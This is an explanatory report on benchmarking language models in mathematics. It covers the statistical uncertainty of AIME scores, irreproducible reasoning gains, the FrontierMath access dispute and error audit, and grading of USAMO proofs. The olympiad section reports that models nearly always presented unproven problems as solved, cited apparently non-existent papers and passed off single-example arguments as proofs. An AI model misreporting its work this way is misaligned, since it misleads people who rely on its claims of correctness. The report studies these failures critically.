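For a model that solves 80% of 30 problems, the standard error is about 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 94%. Part of this uncertainty comes from which problems the organisers happened to choose, and part from luck in the model's attempts. Miller separates the two. Let $x_i$ be the model's chance of solving problem $i$. If it attempts each of $n$ problems $K$ times, the variance of its score is

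$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]}{K}\right).$$

The first term reflects how much the problems differ in difficulty for this model, and the second reflects random variation in its attempts. More attempts shrink only the second. In Miller's example, the chances $x_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is $\frac{1}{12}$ and the second is $\frac{1}{6K}$. The table applies this to a contest of 30 problems. The last column gives the true gap between two such models that a problem-by-problem comparison would detect four times out of five, assuming their chances on the problems have a correlation of 0.5.

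| Attempts per problem | Standard error of one score | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 points | 33 points |
| 4 | 6.5 points | 21 points |
| 10 | 5.8 points | 17 points |
| Unlimited | 5.3 points | 15 points |

The first few extra attempts at each problem greatly reduce the uncertainty in a score, but later ones hardly reduce it at all. Only more problems can reduce the uncertainty that remains. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 problems, but this figure depends on a mistake. He says that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance of the gap by a third, but his formula gives a half. The corrected figure is about 730, which is still more than twenty years of AIME problems.

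Miller also warns against treating repeated attempts as separate problems. In the example above, counting four attempts at 30 problems as 120 problems would give a standard error of 4.6 points, which is smaller than the error would be even with unlimited attempts at the same 30 problems. Balunovic and colleagues appear to have made this mistake. They give GPT-5's 95.0% a margin of 3.9 points, which is what the formula yields for 120 problems. For 30 problems it yields 7.8, and the right margin lies between the two. Their margin is wide enough to cover GPT-5's score if it attempted the same problems again, but probably too narrow to cover its score on a new contest. They also drew 100 solutions per problem from four models and found that averages over four attempts were stable, but this finding also applies only to repeated runs on the same problems.

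### Comparing models problem by problem

Suppose model A solves 26 of 30 problems and model B solves 20. The totals alone give a gap of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 10.6, just short of significance. But the evidence is stronger if A solved every problem B solved and six more. If the models were equally good, B would be as likely as A to be the one that solved each of those six, and the same model would solve all six only $2/2^6 \approx 3\%$ of the time.

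If A instead solved nine problems that B missed, while B solved three that A missed, each model's total would be unchanged. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that A is better. The problems that both models solved or both missed don't affect either calculation. A paired comparison is usually more precise because models tend to miss the same problems. It also removes the effect of getting an easy or hard paper.

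MathArena compares models with a paired permutation test. A program repeatedly swaps two models' results on randomly chosen problems and counts how often the gap between their scores is as large as the real one. The team then gives each model a range of possible ranks. GPT-5 scored highest on AIME 2025, but its range was 1 to 9. Over all four contests, the range narrowed to 1 to 4.

### Gains that vanished in a second test

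Many papers in early 2025 claimed better reasoning on the basis of AIME 2024 scores, often from one or a few attempts per problem. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested how much such scores depend on experimental details. They ran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines a program's random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure can't be a standard deviation for AIME, because independent attempts at 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. It is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. Even so, a single lucky run could look like a substantial improvement.

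Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, also moved average scores by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures often gave better but less stable scores. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results, because a model that solves a problem 60% of the time might then always solve it or always fail. That shifts the variation from between attempts to between problems, where repeated attempts can't average it out.

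Changing top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, moved scores by up to 8 points. A tight limit on reply length lowered scores by cutting solutions off. Unlike Qwen2.5-Math-7B, models trained as assistants did worse without their chat template.

Running the same models on five computer clusters also gave AIME 2024 averages that differed by up to 8 points. Much of this difference may be chance. An average over ten runs of these models has a standard error of about 2 points, so the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 4 or 5 points even on the same cluster.

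Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under uniform conditions, running each model ten times on AIME. The table shows how much each one improved on the model its developers started from.

| Model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 |
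| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 |

All but OpenThinker used reinforcement learning. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but these disappeared. Light-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model, also showed no significant gain. DeepScaleR was the only model built on R1-Distill whose improvement clearly held up on both years' AIME tests.

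Hochlehnert and colleagues also count STILL-3 among the models without a significant gain, which seems too strict for AIME 2024. Its gain of 6.0 points there is about 2.6 times the standard error from run-to-run variation, so the model probably did get better at those 30 problems. Its gain on AIME 2025 was well within run-to-run variation.

LIMR gained ten points on the 2024 problems and none on the 2025 ones, which Hochlehnert and colleagues call overfitting. Its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete leaked AIME 2024 problems, so training may have brought out memorised material. The 2025 problems were also harder for these models, so a small improvement was less likely to show. But OpenThinker's gain shows that a 7-billion-parameter model could do much better on them after learning to imitate a larger model's written solutions.

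### When the leading models became indistinguishable

Balunovic and colleagues predicted that models might saturate final-answer contests as early as 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks*, the MathArena team's May 2026 report, confirmed this. It gives GPT-5.5 a score of 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026 and says that these contests no longer help to distinguish leading models. Vals AI had already stopped testing new models on AIME. In its final table, from April 2026, twelve models score between 95.4% and 98.1%. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* is 99.0%.

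| Contest | Best score | Model | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 95.0% | GPT-5 | MathArena |
| AIME 2025 | 99.0% | GPT-5.2 | Artificial Analysis |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 98.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Vals AI |
| HMMT February 2025 | 92.5% | Grok 4 | MathArena |
| AIME 2026 | 97% | GPT-5.5 | MathArena |
| HMMT February 2026 | 97% | GPT-5.5 | MathArena |

The contests had become poor at ranking the best models well before that, as GPT-5's range of 1 to 9 shows. With one attempt per problem, even a flawless model would need to beat a rival on at least six problems for its lead to be statistically significant, because five problems would all favour the same model by chance 6% of the time. A perfect score would therefore be statistically indistinguishable from 25 out of 30, or 83%.

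AIME and HMMT are still useful for comparing smaller models, and researchers still use them to test new training methods. The small number of problems remains a drawback for that purpose, as Hochlehnert and colleagues show.

### Which levels of difficulty are solved

The AIME mixes easy and hard problems, so a model's score gives little idea of which ones it can solve. Epoch AI rated the problems from the 2025 AIME, USAMO and International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) on a common difficulty scale. It combined the Art of Problem Solving's contest ratings with a finer scale for olympiad problems by Evan Chen, a coach of the American IMO team.

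| Rating | Problems | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME, numbers 1 to 13 | Several models above 95% |
| 6 | AIME, numbers 14 and 15 | GPT-5 at 69% |
| 7 | Easier USAMO and IMO problems | Models had solved each at least once |
| 8 | Medium USAMO and IMO problems | Developers reported solutions to all four |
| 9 | Hardest USAMO and IMO problems | No solutions to either of the two |

Epoch AI attributes the gap at rating 6 to unreliability, because GPT-5 solved each of the four AIME problems in at least one of four attempts. The evidence for rating 8 was thinner, since it came partly from unreleased models and from a run that xAI conducted itself. The public version of Google's Deep Think failed all ten attempts at each of two older IMO problems, rated 8 and 9, that Epoch AI gave it.

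The upper half of the table is now out of date. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME 2026, losing the equivalent of about one problem in 30. Even if all its errors were on the four hardest problems, it solved about three quarters of those. It also scored 98.2% on USAMO 2026, which has six proof problems worth 7 points each. A zero on any one problem would have limited it to 83%. The third and sixth problems on an average USAMO are rated 9 on Epoch AI's scale, so unless the 2026 paper was unusually easy, models can now solve some problems at that level too.

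### Harder sets to replace the contests

The MathArena team searched major high-school contests from 2025 for final-answer problems that were still hard, and tested them on the leading models of that August. The team put the 12 problems that none of the models solved into a set called Apex, and 48 others that at least one model failed to solve into the Apex Shortlist. By May 2026 the best scores were 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist.

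Apex scores need more caution than contest scores. The problems were chosen because a set of models failed them, so those models start at zero, and some of the later rise could come from problems they would have solved on another try. The problems had also been public for months, so newer models may have trained on them, and Apex therefore lacks the main advantage of a new contest. With 12 problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of nearly 12 points.

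In 2025 the MathArena team rejected Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest for younger pupils, because models had saturated it. *Beyond Benchmarks* made it useful again by presenting each problem as a single image. GPT-5.5 scored 94.9%, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.3%, lower than its average on the much harder final-answer contests.

To get a steady supply of new and harder problems, the team uses research papers from the preprint server arXiv in three regularly updated tests. In ArXivMath, the model must find a number, formula or other specific result from a recent abstract. For BrokenArXiv, the team alters a paper's claim to make it false and asks the model to prove it. The model passes if it identifies the error or reports that it has no proof. ArXivLean requires a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

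| Model, May 2026 | Final-answer contests, including Apex | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv | ArXivLean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 74.1% | 71.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 67.0% | 37.7% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 66.4% | 16.2% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 4.5% | not tested |

BrokenArXiv separates these models far better than the contests do. It has 87 statements, and the 34-point gap between the two GPT models is nearly five times its standard error. But a model that refused to prove anything would get full marks, so the score is evidence of mathematical ability only alongside a test that rewards solving problems. ArXivLean has 41 problems, so the difference between 17.1% and 14.6% is one proof.

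## FrontierMath, its disputed access and its error audit

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred problems, from undergraduate to current research level, that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Contest problems become public after the contest, but Epoch AI keeps all but a dozen FrontierMath problems secret and can reuse them for years. In November 2024, no model it tested solved more than 2% of the set. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest part. Between those dates, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI owned most of the problems and could see most of the solutions, and later that 42% of the problems had contained errors. The two scores also come from different parts and versions of the set, so the gap between them is a poor measure of progress.

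### Answers that are hard to guess

More than 60 mathematicians helped build the first version of FrontierMath, including professors and olympiad question writers. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) requires each problem to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. Someone who hasn't done the mathematics must also have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer, so many answers are very large numbers. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist who looked at some of the research-level problems, thought solving them would take an expert in the field, or perhaps a graduate student in a related field working with an AI and algebra software.

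Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and, from mid-2025, another 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI published ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4 as samples, and scored models on the remaining 290 and 48.

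The harness gives a model more help than most tests do. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can run Python code any number of times, for up to 30 seconds each time, and submits its answer as a short Python function that must also finish within 30 seconds. It can use up to 1,000,000 tokens per problem, counting both what it reads and what it writes. The harness makes it submit an answer at 660,000 tokens. Wrong and missing answers both score zero.

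Until November 2025 the token budget was a tenth that size. GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1 to 3 with the small budget and 29% with the large one. With the small budget, it ran out of tokens on only 3% of the problems, so part of the gain must be chance.

### What a program can't check

Mathematicians mostly prove statements, but the FrontierMath program only checks answers. The rule about guessing also excludes asking whether a conjecture is true, one of the most natural research questions, because a random guess would be right half the time. An author who wants to test a theorem therefore has to find a number that depends on it. For example, instead of asking for a proof of a formula that counts certain arrangements, the author can ask for the exact count in one very large case. But a solver can get that number without proving the formula, by working out a few small cases and spotting the pattern.

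Models sometimes solve FrontierMath problems in ways the problem authors didn't intend. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* quotes several authors on how GPT-5.2 Pro and related models solved their problems. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, found the solutions to his two problems valid, but both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. The number theorist Ken Ono was generally favourable about another solution but found its explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Epoch AI allows web searches, and finding the right paper is a real research skill, but the author had meant to test a different one.

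Sometimes the format does reveal a missing proof. One author thinks models get the wrong number for his problem because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. When he had to try to prove it in his own research, he found that the truth was more subtle. Models can also do more than the format requires. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved one problem, the topologist Joel Hass proposed a harder formulation, which it also solved.

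### Who could see the solutions

Writing hundreds of original research-level problems is expensive, so Epoch AI approached several possible funders. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned the 300 problems that became Tiers 1 to 3. Under the terms set out in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

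Epoch AI also needed permission to name its sponsor. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its model o3 that December. Epoch AI then made the partnership public, but it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions until January 2025, after contributors and other researchers had raised questions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known these details. The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI concedes that it should have been more systematic and open with them.

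One complaint is that mathematicians who don't want to work for an AI company can't refuse if they don't know one is involved. Another is that OpenAI announced a record score on a test whose solutions it had and its competitors didn't. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, said at the time that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Even a developer that keeps such a promise can use the problems to choose between versions of a model or to improve its harness, and Balunovic and colleagues count such selection as contamination too.

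### Two scores for o3

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model had passed 2%. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it the following April. The gap was wider for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. OpenAI's announcement had also given a lower figure for o3, about 10%, but most people quoted the higher one.

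Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives some possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing time. It also tested on the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, while Epoch AI used the later set of 290.

The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap for o3. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 correct answers. Suppose that all 29 were among OpenAI's 180 problems and that o3 could also solve the ten sample problems that Epoch AI no longer scores. Its score would then be 39 out of 180, or 22%, which is still less than OpenAI reported.

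Computing time probably matters more. Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at Epoch AI, read the solutions from OpenAI's high-scoring run of o3-mini. They were extremely long, and the model used the extra length to catch its mistakes and try again. So the higher scores may be genuine results of a setup the public couldn't use, while Epoch AI's scores are a better guide to what customers got.

However, OpenAI had the statements and solutions of all 180 problems in its test, because Epoch AI didn't withhold any until the next version. The December score therefore can't show how o3 would have done on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have.

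### What held-out problems can settle

In the original version of Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI has the statements of all 290 scored problems and the solutions to 237 of them. Only Epoch AI holds the other 53 solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 scored problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. The table compares two OpenAI models on both groups.

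| Model and tier | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% (7 of 28) | 55% (11 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI sees no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result. The model solved ten research-level problems whose solutions its developer did not have, so access to solutions can't explain its success on those ten.

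It is harder to tell whether access raised the scores on the other problems, because the comparison only works if both groups are equally difficult. In Tier 4 they probably aren't. If GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 solved problems had fallen into the two groups by chance, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems are therefore probably easier for models, which could hide a benefit from access to the other 28. GPT-5.4 Pro's similar split adds little evidence, because that model probably solved many of the same problems.

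In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI randomly chose which of the later problems would have their solutions withheld, so the two groups should be more alike. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points lower on the held-out group. The standard error of that gap is about 7.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 5 points better to 25 points worse. Epoch AI correctly calls the difference not significant, but with only 53 problems, even a large advantage could go undetected.

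OpenAI also has the statements of those 53 problems. They could be useful even without the solutions, because the Qwen experiments showed that training a model on its own majority-vote answers can raise its score. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with FrontierMath. Tier 4 is better protected, because OpenAI received neither the statements nor the solutions of its held-out problems. Even those problems are not fully secret, since anyone who tests a closed model has to send them to its developer's servers. A freely downloadable model can be run elsewhere, and Epoch AI ran one of DeepSeek's on another company's servers for data security.

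A more informative test would compare OpenAI's models with those of a company that has seen neither group of problems. If Anthropic's Claude also did better on the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems, those problems would be easier. If only OpenAI's models did unusually well on the 28 that OpenAI can see, access would be the likely reason.

A model can get a very high total score without access, and whatever advantage OpenAI had wasn't enough to keep its model in first place. On the corrected version of Tier 4 in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

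### From one error in twenty to two in five

In November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample of problems had found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI also estimated around the original release that 7% of problems were faulty because of a fatal ambiguity or a mistake in the stored answer or checking program. By October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems but cautiously assumed an error rate of 10%.

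More errors surfaced as models improved. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one in the checking program and one in the problem statement. Correcting them raised GPT-5.2's score at its "high" setting by two problems out of 48, or 4.2 percentage points. Epoch AI also found a mistake in the statement of a public sample problem. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed but not for the one its author intended.

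On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. People then checked the problems, and version 2 came out on 12 June.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

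Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical. A mistake in one condition can completely change a twelve-digit answer.

The early reviews probably missed so many errors because checking such a problem properly means solving it again, which can take an expert days. A reviewer who reads the author's solution instead can easily accept the author's mistake. The first error estimate for GSM8K was also too low, although its problems take only minutes to solve again. With strong models, reviewers can look for errors as Vendrow and colleagues did in older benchmarks, by inspecting the problems where models disagree with the stored answer. This would hardly have worked on FrontierMath in 2024, because models solved almost none of it.

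Epoch AI says that models rank similarly on version 2 but that all scores are higher. GPT-5.4 Pro's results illustrate how much an error rate this high can matter. The model scored 38% on the original Tier 4, or 18 of 48 problems. Epoch AI later removed seven of those problems and corrected at least ten more, so only 29 to 31 were sound in their original form. If every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the model had solved 18 of about 30 sound problems, or 60%, and even a flawless solver could have scored only 60 to 65% on the original Tier 4. This is an upper estimate of the errors' effect, because some may not have affected the marking.

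### Was 70% a limit of the models?

Eight months before the corrected version, Epoch AI estimated how much of FrontierMath the models of the time could solve with unlimited attempts. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Greg Burnham argued that if any model has solved a problem even once, later models will probably solve it reliably. He therefore counted every problem in Tiers 1 to 3 that any model had solved in any run.

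He began with 32 runs of GPT-5. It solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of the 32. Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer new problems:

| Runs | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

The gain shrank by about one point per doubling. If that continued, the next doubling would add half a point and later ones nothing, so GPT-5 would never reach 50%. Burnham added 95 runs of other models and setups. Together, the 127 runs solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. For unlimited attempts, he allowed 1 more point for GPT-5, 6 for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and 6 for all the rest, which brought the total to 70%. He assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty and concluded that these models probably couldn't solve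 the remaining 20%.

The audit undermines that last step because it found errors in 128 of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1 to 3. If the same share applies to the 290 scored problems, about 124 were faulty and 166 were sound, which is close to the 165 that models had solved.

Models can match the stored answer to a faulty problem, as they did on GSM8K, so the closeness of the two numbers doesn't mean that models had already solved every sound problem. The number of sound problems solved depends on how many faulty ones were also counted as solved, which Epoch AI's published totals don't reveal. The next table works through four possibilities. Its last column assumes that models would have solved the faulty problems, if corrected, as often as the sound ones.

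| Faulty problems solved anyway | Sound problems solved | Share of the 125 unsolved problems due to errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 25% | 81% | 55% |
| 50% | 62% | 12% |
| 57% | 57% | none |

The last row, where errors make no difference, is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's description of the errors as critical and with the higher scores on version 2. Wrong stored answers would also explain some patterns that Burnham attributed to the models. He had GPT-5 attempt each of ten problems that no model had solved 100 more times, and it solved none. This would be expected if many of the stored answers were wrong, since extra attempts at a faulty problem seldom help. Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same problems. Burnham took this as a sign that they have similar skills, but a wrong stored answer would also make them all fail.

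The first row errs in the other direction. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 145 of the original Tiers 1 to 3 problems, or 50%. If none of those 145 were faulty, it had solved 87% of the sound problems. Fable 5, a newer model that did much better on the hardest problems, later led the corrected Tiers 1 to 3 with a score that was also 87%, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 145 probably included some faulty problems.

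Errors therefore probably explain a substantial part of the limit Burnham found, perhaps half of it. This is an inference from totals, but Epoch AI could test it directly by counting how many of the 165 solved problems it later corrected.

Some of the other unsolved problems were also closer to being solved than they seemed. Burnham gives the example of a ten-step problem where a model gets each step right half the time. The model would solve the whole problem in one of every $2^{10} = 1024$ attempts, so it would need about 710 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. It would usually fail in a test with 32 or even 132 attempts. But if it got each step right 80% of the time, it would solve the problem in about one attempt out of nine.

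### Tier 4 before and after the correction

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The website AI World later listed o4-mini in first place with 6.3% (three problems), while most other leading models scored zero. The table shows the best results that followed.

| Date | Version | Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 1 | o4-mini | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
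| October 2025 | 1 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Late 2025 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| January 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| Early 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| June 2026 | 2 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| September 2026 | 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The early gains were small in absolute terms. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that GPT-5 Pro led Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, which is not a significant difference. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. But the best score on version 1 rose sixfold over the whole period, far more than chance could explain.

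The jump from 38% to 88% in the middle of the table reflects both better models and better reference answers. If GPT-5.4 Pro had actually solved about 60% of the sound problems, the corrected answers account for roughly 20 of those 50 points and better models for the other 30. The split could be quite different if the errors affected the marking less.

The last figure comes from OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*. Version 2 has 43 Tier 4 problems, two of which are public, so the score covers 41. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of them. Other scores in OpenAI's table support a total of 41, since 87.8% for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is 36 of 41, and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5 is 30 of 41. GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% is slightly above the 82.9% that 34 of 41 would give, which may be due to rounding. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort setting, which tends to raise scores a little.

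With only 41 problems, the 95% interval for Astra's score runs from about 87% to nearly 100%. Its lead of four problems over Fable 5 isn't statistically significant by itself. Even if Fable 5 solved nothing that Astra missed, the two would differ on only four problems, and if they were equally good, the same model would solve all four an eighth of the time.

Access to solutions can't explain a score this high. Even if all seven removed problems came from the 20 that Epoch AI originally held out, 13 of those 20 remain in the set. Astra missed only one problem in the whole set, so it solved at least 12 of the held-out problems.

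OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" Tier 4 and quotes Burnham as calling the moment the end of one era and the start of another. The saturation claim is clearly true in the sense that the best model has almost nothing left to solve.

The tier was not yet saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' definition, because the leading models' scores differed too much. The best of the five models in OpenAI's table solved 40 problems and the worst solved 30. With an effective size of $\sqrt{41} \approx 6.4$, the standard error of that gap is 18.5 points, the normalised range is 1.32 and the saturation index is 0.18, which counts as low. Tier 4 can still separate Opus 5 from Astra, but it can no longer measure how much a new model improves on Astra. To measure that, Epoch AI has turned to problems nobody has solved yet, which have no stored answer that could be wrong.

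## Olympiad proofs, flawed problems and how they are graded

One problem at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is about the fraction

$$\frac{\binom{n}{0}^k+\binom{n}{1}^k+\dots+\binom{n}{n}^k}{n+1}.$$

Contestants had to find every positive integer $k$ that makes the expression a whole number for every $n$. The answer is easy to guess from small cases. For $n = 2$ the expression is $(2 + 2^k)/3$, which is a whole number only if $k$ is even, and $k = 2$ and $k = 4$ also work for the next few $n$. This suggests that the answer is all even numbers, which is correct, and final-answer grading would give the guess full marks. The olympiad also requires a proof that every even $k$ works for every $n$, which is nearly all of the work. The reasoning model QwQ reached the right answer in one attempt but got no points.

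### Eleven models at the 2025 USA olympiad

For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models on the six USAMO problems within hours of their release. Each model wrote four solutions to every problem. The four markers had been on national olympiad teams or had reached the last stage of team selection. Each solution was marked out of 7 by two of them, so the maximum score for the six problems was 42.

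| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | Other four problems | Total of 42 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 4% |
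| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4% |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 3% |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3% |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2% |

The seven weakest models produced 168 solutions, and only one, by Grok 3, got all 7 points. The four strongest models were added after the first round of marking. Some were released after the problems were public, and the markers could partly tell which model had written a solution. Their scores are therefore a little less reliable than the others.

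o3-mini got 2% of the points here, although it had solved 86.7% of that year's AIME problems. Part of that gap is due to difficulty, since even the easiest olympiad problems are harder than most of the AIME. But on Epoch AI's scale, they are only one step above the last AIME problems, and o3-mini averaged half a point out of 7 on the first one. The requirement to write a proof probably accounts for much of the rest.

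The most common fault was flawed logic, such as an unjustified step or a crucial claim dismissed as trivial. Calculations were usually sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro also cited papers that don't seem to exist. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models nearly always presented the problem as solved. The exceptions were two o3 answers, which stated that they lacked a rigorous proof.

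### A true conclusion from a single example

The second olympiad problem is about a polynomial $P$ of degree $n$ with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. For some $k < n$, every degree-$k$ divisor of $P$ has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that $P$ has a nonreal root.

A natural approach is to suppose that all the roots are real and look for a divisor with no zero coefficient, which would contradict the condition. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tried this with the roots $1, 2, \dots, n$. The coefficients of the divisor $(x-1)(x-2)\cdots(x-k)$ alternate in sign, so none of them is zero. This contradicts the condition, and the model concluded that $P$ must have a nonreal root.

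The conclusion is true and the calculation is correct, but the argument covers only one polynomial. If the roots are $-1$, $1$ and $2$, for example, the divisor $(x-1)(x+1) = x^2 - 1$ has no $x$ term. Another divisor, $(x-1)(x-2) = x^2 - 3x + 2$, gives the contradiction, but a proof must show that every set of real roots has a suitable divisor. The model's average score on this problem was zero.

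Petrov and colleagues link such leaps to training that rewards final answers. Extending a pattern from a few small cases often gives the right number, so this training rewards it even when the model can't prove the pattern. They see the same influence in QwQ's solution to the problem about even $k$. The model wrote that all even numbers work, but then boxed 2 as its answer after reasoning that the box needed a single number.

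### From 5% to 98%

The best models quickly closed the gap between finding answers and writing proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USA olympiad, losing 3 of 168 points over four attempts. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. Even Step 3.5 Flash, the lowest-scoring of the seven models listed, got 44.6%, more than any model in the 2025 test.

*Beyond Benchmarks* compares these results with a best score of just below 5% the year before. That figure leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25%, apparently because it counts only models released before the 2025 contest, though *Proof or Bluff?* treats Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of those models. The improvement is very large from either starting point.

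Good final answers still don't guarantee good proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the MathArena team's final-answer contests but scored 21 points lower on the olympiad. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on the contests and 47.0% on the olympiad. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that the olympiad's six problems are too few to rank models reliably, so small score differences mean little.

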